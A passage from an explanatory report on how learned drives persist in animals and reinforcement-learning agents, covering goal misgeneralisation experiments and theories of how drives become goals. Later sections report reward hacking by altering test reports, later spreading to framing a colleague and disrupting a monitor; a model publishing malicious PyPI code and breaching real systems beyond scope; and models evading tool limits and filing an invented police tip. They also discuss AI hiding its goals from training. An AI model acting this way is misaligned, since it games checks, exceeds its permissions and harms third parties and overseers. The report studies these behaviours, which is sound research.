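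The objective explains why a long-established drive is harder to drop. For a single choice with a fixed default, the policy that best balances reward against the cost of departing from the default is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/λ)

where R(a) is the reward for action a. Suppose that leaving a surplus key on the floor is worth 3 units more than collecting it, and λ = 1.

| Chance that the default collects the key | Chance that the agent collects it |
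|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

The agent has the same information about the key in each row, and only the strength of the default differs. If leaving the key were worth 10 units more, the agent would collect it less than 1% of the time even with the strongest of these defaults. A large enough difference in value therefore overrides a drive of this kind.

Moskovitz and colleagues found the pattern expected from this calculation when they simulated contingency degradation. The longer the agent had earned rewards by responding, the longer it kept responding after the rewards stopped depending on its responses. Disabling the default network weakened this effect. The simulation reproduces results from animals but fits people less well, since Molinero and colleagues found no effect of extra practice in their students. The students' practice may have been too short to build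 a strong default, or defaults may be easier for people to override than for the simulated agent.

A default can also persist without showing in behaviour. In another simulation, the agent chose between options that differed in several features. With a large penalty for departing from the default, it relied on a single feature. With a smaller penalty, the control policy took the other features into account, so the agent's choices no longer showed the one-feature rule, but the default network still held it.

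Moskovitz and colleagues do not expect such drives to disappear as computing power becomes cheaper, because in their theory simplicity helps an agent learn as well as saving resources. In a grid of rooms, their agent found shortest paths to new goals after fewer attempts than an agent trained without the penalties. The penalties were part of the agent's design, however. Many reinforcement-learning systems penalise departures from some reference policy, but this account gives much less reason to expect a default to survive in a system without such a penalty.

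### What training never tests

Often a drive survives simply because it never costs the agent any reward during training, so nothing corrects it.

Suppose every training maze has more chests than keys. An agent that collects every key then acts exactly like one that collects only the keys it can use, so both get the same rewards and training cannot favour the second over the first. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. If training leaves out just 10 situations, each with 4 possible actions, more than a million policies (4¹⁰) behave identically in training. Which one the agent learns depends on other influences, such as its initial weights and how easily the network learns each rule. "Collect keys" is probably easier to learn than "count the chests, then collect that many keys".

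Adding a planner does not remove the ambiguity, because the agent may also learn from training how to choose between the planner and its drives. If both always led to the same action during training, the rewards did not teach the agent which to follow when they conflict. An agent could therefore have a planner that can work out that the surplus keys are useless, but no learned tendency to let the planner override the drives.

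Ruthenis extends the point to goals that fail in training, but only rarely. Suppose an agent's goal agrees with the training objective in 95% of cases, the agent succeeds at 60% of what it attempts, and a success earns reward only when the goal and the objective agree. Its score is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Training can raise this score by correcting the goal or by making the agent better at pursuing it. Perfectly correcting the goal would raise it to 0.60, while increasing the success rate to 70% would raise it to 0.665, so most of the available improvement comes from skill.

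That balance changes as the agent improves. At a success rate of 99%, perfect skill would add less than 0.01 to the score, while correcting the goal would add about 0.05. Ruthenis thinks a very capable agent might by then hide its real goal so that training does not change it. Turner does not accept arguments that such deception is likely, and thinks they rest on the same loose reasoning about selection. If the agent does not hide its goal, the calculation suggests that a mismatch will last while the agent improves rapidly, and that training will then put increasing pressure on the agent to correct it.

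A drive loses this protection when training includes situations where the drive fails. In the maze described earlier, wasting one step before fetching the useful key lowers the value of the starting position from 8.1 to 7.29. If surplus keys were common in training, this small loss would recur often enough to weaken the habit of collecting them. But the designers would have to think of including them.

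### Avoidance and missing evidence

A drive to avoid something can itself create such a gap in the agent's experience. In the classic experiments that Richard Solomon, Lyman Wynne and colleagues published in 1953, dogs learned to jump over a barrier when a warning signal came on, to avoid a shock. *Avoidance learning*, a 2015 review of theories in this field, reports that the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned the shock off for good. A dog that jumps in time feels no shock whether the equipment is on or off, so jumping keeps it from learning that the shock is off.

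*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement-learning model of the process. After a warning light, the simulated animal moves through six states, with a shock in the last. Repeated shocks give each earlier state a negative value. The animal then learns to jump to safety from the first state. It now rarely enters the later states, so their values hardly change when the shocks stop.

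Real rodents behaved much like this in an experiment the model reproduces. At first they received shocks about ten seconds after the light and could not escape. The experimenters then made escape possible and turned off the shocks at the same time. Even without shocks, the animals jumped sooner and sooner over the next 20 trials. They kept avoiding for many more trials, but the habit eventually decayed, and after 270 trials they were staying in place past the time when the shock used to come.

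Moutoussis and colleagues attribute the decay to mistakes. An animal occasionally jumps late, passes through one of the feared states unharmed, and learns that this state is a little less bad. It then lingers there more often and learns more. Their general argument uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(safe | no harm) = p / [p + q(1 − p)]

Here p is the agent's prior probability that the situation is safe, and q is the chance of escaping harm on one visit if it is dangerous. If p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, one harmless visit raises the probability of safety from 5% to about 10%. Ten harmless visits raise it to 98%. An agent that always avoids the situation stays at 5%, and one that slips once in every 50 trials needs about 500 trials to reach 98%. Avoidance can delay the correction of a false belief for a very long time, but in this model it cannot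 make the belief stronger.

The quickest remedy is to block the response. Therapists do this for obsessive-compulsive disorder by having a patient enter a feared situation without performing the usual protective behaviour. In the simulation, removing the option to jump let the animal discover that the last state was harmless. The treatment only had to reduce the negative values enough for the animal to begin exploring again.

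Missing evidence is only part of the explanation, because avoidance can persist even after an animal has received that evidence. Before one test, Solomon's group repeatedly gave dogs the warning without any shock, a procedure that normally reduces fear, and the dogs still jumped. Wistar Kyoto rats can reduce their avoidance during a session without shocks and then avoid again on the first trial of the next session, according to *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability*. Housing the rats in pairs made them stop sooner within a session, but they still began the next one by avoiding.

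Longer training may also make animals slower to learn that a danger has passed. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* (2020), rats trained for either 8 or 20 days to move to a safe platform when a tone signaled a shock. The researchers then blocked the platform and played the tone without shocks for four days. The rats trained for 20 days kept freezing more than those trained for 8, although both groups heard the same harmless tones.

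A later study, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024), found less lasting damage. It compared rats that had learned to avoid shocks with yoked partners that received matching shocks but could not control them. In three experiments, two of which kept the platform available, both groups lost their fear of the warning signal to a similar extent once the shocks stopped. Practice at avoiding therefore does not seem to harm the ability to learn in general, though the comparison does not rule out an effect of especially long training.

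People show some persistence too, but it is harder to interpret. Participants in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (2015) could click a red button to prevent a shock. In the next phase, they followed an instruction not to click. When they were free to click again, they did so less than before, but still more often for the signal that had once predicted a shock than for a safe one. Clicking took so little effort that a planner might reasonably keep doing it to avoid even a 1% chance of a shock, so the result is compatible with a sensible precaution as well as with a drive.

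An agent that can plan can also overcome a learned drive by looking for evidence without first giving up the protection the drive provides. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient, whom they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone in them was very well dressed and that people would mock her. The drive kept her from testing this belief by going in, but she could use her model of the situation to plan an easier test. In therapy, she agreed to stand outside a coffee shop for an hour, out of view, and record what people were wearing. Most were dressed casually, and this gave her the courage to start going in.

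This works only if the agent accepts the evidence it finds. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some anxious people treat a harmless visit as a narrow escape and become more afraid. These people behave as though p in the formula were zero, and no number of safe visits can raise it. This is a hypothesis about how such fears grow, and the researchers suggest testing it with brain imaging.

Drives that attract an agent usually aren't protected from contrary evidence in this way. A robot that keeps driving to an empty charging bay finds it empty every time. But an attractive routine can still keep an agent from discovering a better alternative, such as a newly opened shorter route.

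### Drives that direct the planner

A planner could correct a learned drive if it had the right information and enough reason to act. In Ruthenis's model, drives can also set the problem the planner solves, bias its search or override its answer. A better planner may then make a drive more effective.

Ruthenis explains why training might build such connections. A new planner with no target contributes nothing, and aiming it precisely at reward could take many changes to the network, with no benefit until they were nearly complete. The drives already push towards outcomes that tend to come with reward, and they share a channel that signals how strongly each one is active. Linking the planner to that channel is a smaller change that helps at once. For example, the planner could replace a drive's crude estimate of where a predator might be hiding with a better one. Turner thinks planning probably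 develops from drives that control bits of search machinery from the start, which would make the linking step unnecessary. Ruthenis agrees that this is plausible, and on either view the drives direct the planner at first.

A learned drive can determine which problem a planner works on. When the camper in the forest hears a crunching sound, the drive directs the planner to work out where the noise is coming from and how to prepare for a fight. The planner may do this very well without considering whether the forest has any predators. The drive no longer has this control when the planner can choose its own problems. A camper who is certain that the forest has no predators can notice the alarm and dismiss it.

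Susie's fear could have biased her search in a similar way. If the thought of a coffee shop is unpleasant enough, someone arranging to meet a friend may consider parks, offices and restaurants but never think of a coffee shop. They then pick the best of the options they considered, and the omission doesn't look like an error to them because they never compared a coffee shop with the others. The fear doesn't have this effect when someone else raises the option, as when the friend suggests a coffee shop or a therapist proposes an experiment.

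The warehouse robot's detour is an override, which is most useful when there is no time to think. A planner that can foresee an override may be able to prevent it. The robot's planner could schedule heavy lifting for when the robot is already near the charger, or keep the gauge above half so that the cue never appears. Some drives might interfere even with an agent's attempts to revise its own values, which would make them harder to plan around.

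The two theories differ on whether a drive can override an agent's planning. In the model of Moskovitz and colleagues, the control policy always determines the action, and the default policy can only penalize certain choices. In Ruthenis's model, a drive can sometimes determine the action itself. Raising the stakes should help distinguish the models. If losing a delivery became a hundred times worse, an agent of the first kind would almost always skip the useless detour, while one of the second kind might still make it whenever the gauge reached half. The experiments in which people gave a habitual response under time pressure, and the correct one when they had longer, suggest that whether people act on a habit depends partly on whether they have time to finish deliberating.

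## Experiments on drives that outlast their training context

Persistent drives are easier to study in artificial networks than in rats or people, because researchers can control a network's entire training environment and then change one thing. Many of these experiments concern goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward in training. An example is a robot that still avoids the walls in an unfamiliar building but drives to the wrong room.

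### Keys and chests

The maze with too many keys comes from an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple video game. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The top right corner of the screen shows icons of the keys the agent is holding, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons while chests remained unopened.

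Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. That policy scores well when chests are plentiful, because the number of keys then limits how many chests the agent can open. Detours for unneeded keys also reduce the agent's return only slightly. The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a later chest by only about 5%.

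An agent that pursued keys purely as a means could also collect too many if it still assumed that keys were scarce. Walking towards the icons is evidence against this explanation, since it neither opens a chest nor gains a key. It suggests that the sight of a key triggers the pursuit. But the agent may have mistaken the icons for keys in the maze, which could happen whether it wanted keys as a means or for their own sake.

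The experiment is therefore good evidence of a persistent attraction to keys and weaker evidence about its type. The agent had no built-in planner. Its network computed each action from the current screen, without any memory of earlier screens, so the result doesn't show whether a planner would have overridden the attraction. The strength of the attraction is also unclear, because Langosco and colleagues reported that the agent earned much less in the test mazes than in training but gave no count of surplus keys.

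*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the alternatives more precise by defining two goals in a later version of the game, one that rewards only chests and one that also rewards keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour, although an agent with the second goal fetches keys somewhat too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent with the second goal makes long detours for keys that open nothing. Such detours would show that the agent is not a well-informed one that cares only about chests, but they would not show whether it values keys or follows a simple rule to fetch any key it sees.

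### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, another of the games, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results support the explanation that a drive can survive because training never tests it. A similar maze game required more variation in training. The agent had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese was, and it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large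 area.

CoinRun also allowed a rare comparison between what a network does and what it has learned to value. Training produces an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

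If the agent had chosen actions by the critic's values, it would have stopped at the wall or come back. Running right was therefore not a means to the state the critic valued most. This is some of the clearest evidence of a drive in these experiments. But the critic's role was to guide training, not to choose actions, so the mismatch between its values and the agent's behavior need not mean that two parts of the agent were competing for control.

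Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a failing agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two probabilities for the agent's path:

p(path | agent) and p(path | device)

The test compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first averages over many goals the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over simple rules that link what is in front of the agent to a movement. To count as goal misgeneralisation, the agent must earn low reward and take a path that is more probable under the first explanation. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that got lost and moved at random. The test separates competent pursuit from incompetence, but an agent would pass it whether it was following a sub-goal, a terminal goal or a drive that specifies a destination.

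### Inside a maze-solving network

Looking inside a network can narrow the possibilities. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking networks from the earlier study. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner, one of the researchers, found some evidence for shards in this network.

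The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a fork. They tried to predict the network's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors.

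The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. The agent cannot walk through walls, so this would be odd for a planner comparing routes, but it makes sense if seeing cheese nearby triggers an attraction to it. The findings were mostly similar in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in areas of different sizes.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese. About halfway through its layers, the network has 128 grids of numbers, known as channels. In 11 of them, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test these channels, the researchers replaced their numbers with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The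 channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, by tracking the cheese.

The researchers could also redirect the network without retraining it. They set one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in a single channel, to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step of walking directly to the chosen target was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Real cheese attracted the network more strongly than any edit did, so other parts of the network must track it too. The edits also worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner.

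The edits show that the channels supply a location and the rest of the network finds a way there, so the attraction to cheese is more than a stored series of turns. This is similar to a drive that gives a planner its target, although the experiments do not show that this network searches ahead.

The trips to the corner are harder to explain as a sub-goal. The channels registered the cheese in the various places where the researchers put it, so the network had information about its location and the agent had little reason to search the corner for it. The results fit two context-dependent drives better than a single terminal goal with the corner as a means to it. They are weaker evidence against an agent that values both the cheese and the corner and trades one off against the other, as the warehouse robot with two terminal goals did. The main evidence against that alternative is the effect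 of straight-line distance.

### Two goals in sequence

The networks in these experiments trained on one task, but AI developers often train a system on one task and then another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 298 agents to study what happens to a goal once it is no longer rewarded.

The agents moved through small mazes, each containing a coloured object such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. An episode lasted at most 200 steps. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals, and the researchers trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents with two training stages of 3 million steps each. The remaining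 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object worth no points.

After training, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The tests included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

The agents' preferences between objects were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in the training had required this. The researchers rated every object for each agent using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. Ratings based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

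#### Which goal wins

Agents trained on one goal and then another remained attracted to features of the first. One that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses was still strongly attracted to blue objects and to diamonds, as well as to crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that had appeared only in the first goal remained far more attractive than they were to similar agents that had never trained on them.

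The agents were more strongly attracted to features that were more noticeable to the network. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on red crosses mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

The two goals also interacted when they shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became more attracted to red, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the training order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

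#### What predicts it

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The probability that the agent reaches an object when it is the only one in the maze is

P(reach) = e^v / (1 + e^v)

where v is the object's value. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level T. In a simplified version of the model, the colour and the shape share the increase in proportion to their salience, which is how readily the network learns to value them:

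change in a feature's value = (T − v) × (salience of the feature) / (total salience of both features)

Suppose that T = 2, all features start at 0, and all are equally salient.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

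In the third row, the second stage begins with an agent that already likes red, so a red cross has a value of 1 before it has earned any reward. Training needs to add only 1 more, and half of that goes to red, so the agent learns little about crosses. The value of the diamond shape stays at 1, because the second stage contains no diamonds and liking them never reduces the agent's reward. A red diamond is now worth 2.5 and a red cross only 2, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

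This preference for the old goal does not always hold, because features differ in salience and, in the full model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. The fitted salience was 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. For an agent trained on red crosses, the simplified formula therefore assigns about two thirds of the value to the shape and one third to the colour.

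The full model uses 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 87.7% of comparisons, again leaving out near-ties. On the same measure, a version given only the latest goal scored 77.3%, and one given both goals but not their order scored 87.1%, so an agent's earlier training matters a lot, but the order of the goals has only a small effect overall. The full model's accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only the balance between the two objects and ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither.

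These percentages describe agents that the researchers had also used to fit the model. In a stricter test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the behaviour of agents with two. Its error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that was given only the latest goal and 0.378 for random guessing.

The experiment used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training, with a single run for each agent. It gives strong evidence that attractions outlast the task that created them, but not that sub-goals do, because reaching the first object was the rewarded goal of its own task and never a means of reaching the second.

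It is unclear whether the attractions are drives or terminal goals. The consistent ratings look like those of an agent weighing one terminal goal against another. But both objects were always in the maze, so the cue for each attraction was always present. A better test would be to hide the old goal behind a door and see whether the agent opens the door to look for it.

### Cheating learned on coding tasks

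Researchers can use language models to test whether a habit learned on one kind of task spreads to very different ones. The usual example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to earn reward without doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to cheat on the company's coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. They called this spread emergent misalignment.

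Outside researchers did not have access to those models or training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute using four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They trained the models on difficult programming problems and left three ways to cheat. A model could create an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program before the tests ran, or alter the test report so that every test appeared to pass.

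In one version, the instructions described the tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the tricks beforehand from about 70,000 invented documents, and the instructions did not mention the tricks. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

The researchers then gave the models four sets of tests unrelated to programming problems, including scenarios in which a model could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The results varied across tests and runs. The smallest Olmo model, trained with the invented documents, framed the colleague 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another. In those runs it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% and 3.5% of one set of general questions.

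Two comparisons make it harder to attribute all of this to the cheating. Golechha and colleagues gave other copies of the models the same training without the opportunities to cheat, and the smallest Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned. The additional effect of cheating was therefore less certain for that model than for the larger Olmo model. The invented documents also increased misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning.

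Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, might prevent the spread. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is less likely to learn a general disregard for rules. The replication tested six wordings on the smallest Olmo model, ranging from a request to cheat to an instruction not to. The model learned to cheat with all six, and fastest with the request to cheat. Permission did not clearly limit the spread, and the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague occurred with inoculation prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues had obtained clearer results. The two other open models described earlier learned to cheat but showed essentially no broader misconduct, which also suggests that the spread depends on details of the model and its training.

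Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models mostly memorised the tricks, since remembering each one is the simplest solution when there are only three ways to cheat. With a large variety, it might be simpler for a model to learn to look for whatever earns reward, and they expect this to generalise further. In this report's terms, the memorised tricks are a set of heuristics, while for a model that has learned to look for reward, cheating is closer to a sub-goal.

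Some evidence supports the heuristics. In some runs, a model wrote out reasoning about how to solve the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. This was more common when training more strongly penalized departures from the original model, although there were too few comparisons to be sure of the cause. When a reader deleted the written reasoning of one of the published models, it still cheated in all 20 attempts. At least for that model, cheating on familiar problems does not seem to require deliberation. A habit this narrow would not by itself explain the misconduct that did spread, such as framing a colleague.

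### Incidents outside the laboratory

Developers have also found models taking harmful actions outside experiments designed to elicit them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of several such incidents. In the most serious, its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

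The model published malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the code, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Publishing the code was a sub-goal, since the model expected its target to install it. The model kept to this plan despite considerable evidence that it was dealing with real companies, and this persistence needs explaining.

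To investigate, Anthropic edited what the model had just read at points in the incident record and restarted it from there. Just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it took the next step in about 45% of runs either way. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the code by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

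The effect of a reminder to stay within the task faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It could be a learned drive to continue a course of action, triggered by the model's own recent steps, or the result of a planner that gives too little weight to older instructions. The method also has a weakness, because the restarted model reads a record that already contains misconduct and may simply continue the pattern. Whatever the cause, a clear enough statement stopped the behaviour, so it was not a fixed reflex.

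Evidence about the model's training might help decide between these explanations, because a learned drive has to come from training. The company found no single cause in the training. The model's tendency to interpret evidence in favour of continuing appeared in some training records but did not become more common as training went on. In a simulated version of the incident, newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The company thinks changes in training may be responsible.

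The UK AI Security Institute had separately tested the same model on a different break-in exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on, and published its report in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate on that task plausibly lies between about 11% and 35%, so a single run would most likely have shown nothing wrong.

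Less severe cases came to light in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a payment or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the form was a tip to the police that the model had invented. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

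A model that shortens a link after its fetching tool refuses the original address may be pursuing a sub-goal or acting on a learned drive to get past obstacles. It may have worked out that a short link would get it the page it needs for its task. Or training may have rewarded persistence after an error message so often that a refusal now triggers another attempt, whether or not the page is still useful. Both explanations predict the same action, so observing it does not favour either.

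The tests for rats and warehouse robots could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could restart the model just before the refusal and give it the contents of the page, so that it has no reason to fetch it. A model that needed the page only for its task should then stop trying to fetch it. They could also remove the limit, tell the model it is gone, and see whether the model still shortens links. Either test would need many runs, because even a strong tendency may not appear in every run.

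A single incident also doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Estimating that requires counting the times the model met a similar restriction and stopped, and those cases get much less attention. The reasons a model writes down while acting are not a reliable substitute for such tests. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that what the models wrote did not justify so strong a claim.

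## The argument that drives can be treated as sub-goals

If a model shortens web links because of a learned drive, a more capable version of it might notice the drive and ask what it is good for. It could then keep the habit for cases where a short link helps and give it up elsewhere, which is how an agent treats a sub-goal. The general argument has four steps:

1. Training reinforced the drive because it tended to bring about something further.
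2. A capable agent can discover what that further thing is.
3. The agent can then use the drive as a skill where it works and drop it where it fails.
4. The drive therefore needs no authority of its own, and should influence the agent only as far as the agent expects it to be useful.

In the maze, collecting keys let the agent open chests. An agent that discovers this can collect keys while it still has chests to open and ignore any keys it doesn't need. It is still as good at finding keys, but it no longer goes after one just because it sees it.

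### What training reinforced

The first step is roughly true of drives that had a regular effect on reward. But a policy gradient update strengthens every action in a rewarded episode, whether or not the action helped. If the maze agent happened to circle a pillar on its way to a chest, the update made circling pillars more likely. Over many episodes these accidental effects tend to cancel out, because the agent gets just as much reward when it doesn't circle a pillar. Some habits may still remain after limited training, and an agent that looks for the purpose of such a habit will either find none or make one up.

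Even a useful drive had a chain of effects. Picking up a key let the agent open a chest, opening the chest led to reward, and the reward led the engineers to keep that version of the agent. The drive's history does not determine which of these effects was its purpose.

A sub-goal also has to serve a further goal that the agent has, and what training rewarded need not be one of the agent's goals. People like sugar because a taste for ripe fruit helped their ancestors survive and have children, but people who don't want children still like sugar, even if they know where the taste came from. Allport's sailor likewise still longs for the sea when he no longer needs it to earn a living. The first step can therefore suggest a further goal, but it gives the agent no reason to adopt that goal.

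### How a planner could find a drive's target

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis describes how an agent might carry out the second step. The planner first collects statistics on its own drives. It records when each one becomes active, which ones act together or suppress one another, and what happens in the world when the agent follows them.

Waiting for suitable situations to arise is slow, so the planner also simulates them. It constructs a hypothetical state of its world-model, checks how strongly the drive responds, and predicts what would happen if the agent obeyed it. The planner can do this with the machinery it already needs for imagining situations.

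Suppose a delivery robot has a drive to recharge with a strength between 0 and 10, and its planner simulates four cases.

| Battery | Packages waiting | Strength of the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 50 | 2 |
| 20% | 0 | 8 |
| 20% | 50 | 8 |

The strength depends on the battery and not on the packages. The planner can conclude that the drive's target is a full battery.

This knowledge is useful, but the second step requires more. The simulations contain no information about the deliveries that caused training to produce the drive. Ruthenis expects that an agent studying its drives will identify nearby targets like this one but miss the distant ones.

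Pursuing even the nearby target makes an agent more flexible. In a reply to Turner, Ruthenis returns to the camper who becomes alert on hearing crunching noises at night. A camper who works out that the alertness prevents ambushes can invent other precautions, such as watching for movement in tall grass or paying attention to strange smells, even though neither the movement nor the smells trigger the original drive.

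Ruthenis compares two ways training could give an agent's planner access to what its drives contain. Training could rewrite each drive in a form the planner can read, which would take many small changes for every drive. Or it could make the planner better at working out how the rest of the agent behaves, which would help with all the drives at once. Ruthenis thinks the second is probably quicker, which would explain why an agent would study its drives.

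Turner suggests a simpler route in a comment on the essay. A network that learns to predict its own future observations and some of its own internal activity will also learn to predict its drives. For example, it will expect to stop and stare at the doughnuts even when it plans to leave the grocery shop. This supports a modest version of the second step, in which the agent knows what its drives will make it do, though it is harder for the agent to know what they are for.

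Turner also questions Ruthenis's use of a single heuristic for winning at chess, and Ruthenis agrees that a real player would need many. This makes the second step harder. One drive might protect the king and another might keep lines open for the rooks, but neither targets winning. A planner that examined them separately would never find out that they help win games.

### Merging two targets into one outcome

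Ruthenis answers that the planner should consider drives together. If two drives each hold a variable near some value, and this keeps a third variable further along the causal chain steady, the planner can guess that both drives serve to keep the third variable steady. It then pursues that goal directly.

For example, suppose a bakery robot prepares water for dough. One drive makes it take 2 litres from the hot tap, which runs at 60°C, and another makes it take 4 litres from the cold tap, at 15°C. The temperature of the mixture is

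T = (60 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 6 = 30°C

The robot notices that the water always comes out at 30°C and concludes that this is what the two drives were for. Then the boiler develops a fault, and the hot tap runs at only 45°C. The old amounts would now give (45 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 6 = 25°C. A robot with the original drives still pours 2 litres of hot water and 4 litres of cold, but a robot that has merged them into the goal of 30°C water pours 3 litres of each, because (45 × 3 + 15 × 3) / 6 = 30°C.

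Ruthenis stresses that the agent stops caring about the original targets once it has merged them. In the bakery, the amounts of 2 and 4 litres are now only a method that works when the hot water is at 60°C. The merged goal also takes over the influence of the two original targets, with roughly their combined strength. This is a small example of the argument's third step, and here the change is clearly an improvement.

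Ruthenis also gives less comfortable examples. A vain man grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he decides that he really valued things that signal high status, and he would now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. His childhood self would not have understood the trade. In another example, a woman who instinctively recoils from killing concludes that she does so because she dislikes people dying, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer to save others.

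These people have understood their drives if the merged goal is the right one; otherwise, they have abandoned them. Ruthenis therefore considers merging dangerous in AI systems. An AI that started out fond of people might decide that it had only liked them as an instance of something more general, and replace them with another instance.

#### Several goals can fit

The bakery robot's conclusion about temperature was a guess, because its two drives are also consistent with other purposes, for which different actions would be best when the boiler is faulty.

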